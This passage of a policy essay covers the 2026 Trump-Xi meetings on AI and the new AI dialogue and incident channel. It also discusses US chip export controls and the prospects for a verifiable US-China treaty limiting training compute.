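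Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In Washington they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the dialogue to cover good practice in testing advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgement in command.

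The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced mixed signals. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A day later, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details of what they would contain, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

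Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule governs how armed forces use AI, so a country could follow it while training models of any size.

The "joint guardrails" could in principle include a compute limit. Trump objected to global rules, so a limit for two countries wouldn't directly contradict his position. But nothing announced so far requires either country to declare its chips or admit inspectors, and without those steps neither could check the other's compliance.

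Some of what the two countries have agreed could still help a later treaty. A working incident channel would shorten the time governments need to respond to a suspected violation. Exchanging information on how to test models is close to the first step Peter Barnett recommends, although he would also have the two countries share the locations of their major data centres.

Recent US chip policy has more complicated effects. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. This may slow Chinese AI development, but it works against the idea of offering countries remote access in place of their own chips. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it can still buy under licence, as it tries to build its own supply. A larger Chinese chip industry would give inspectors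 a second supply chain to follow. Trump has also said he won't allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, which would make their future chips easier to consolidate.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The nuclear test-ban negotiations that began in 1958 took five years to produce a treaty, which left out the tests that were hardest to detect. If talks on a compute limit began in Miami and took as long, threefold annual progress would reduce the assumed requirement from 100,000 H100s to about 410 by the time of signing.
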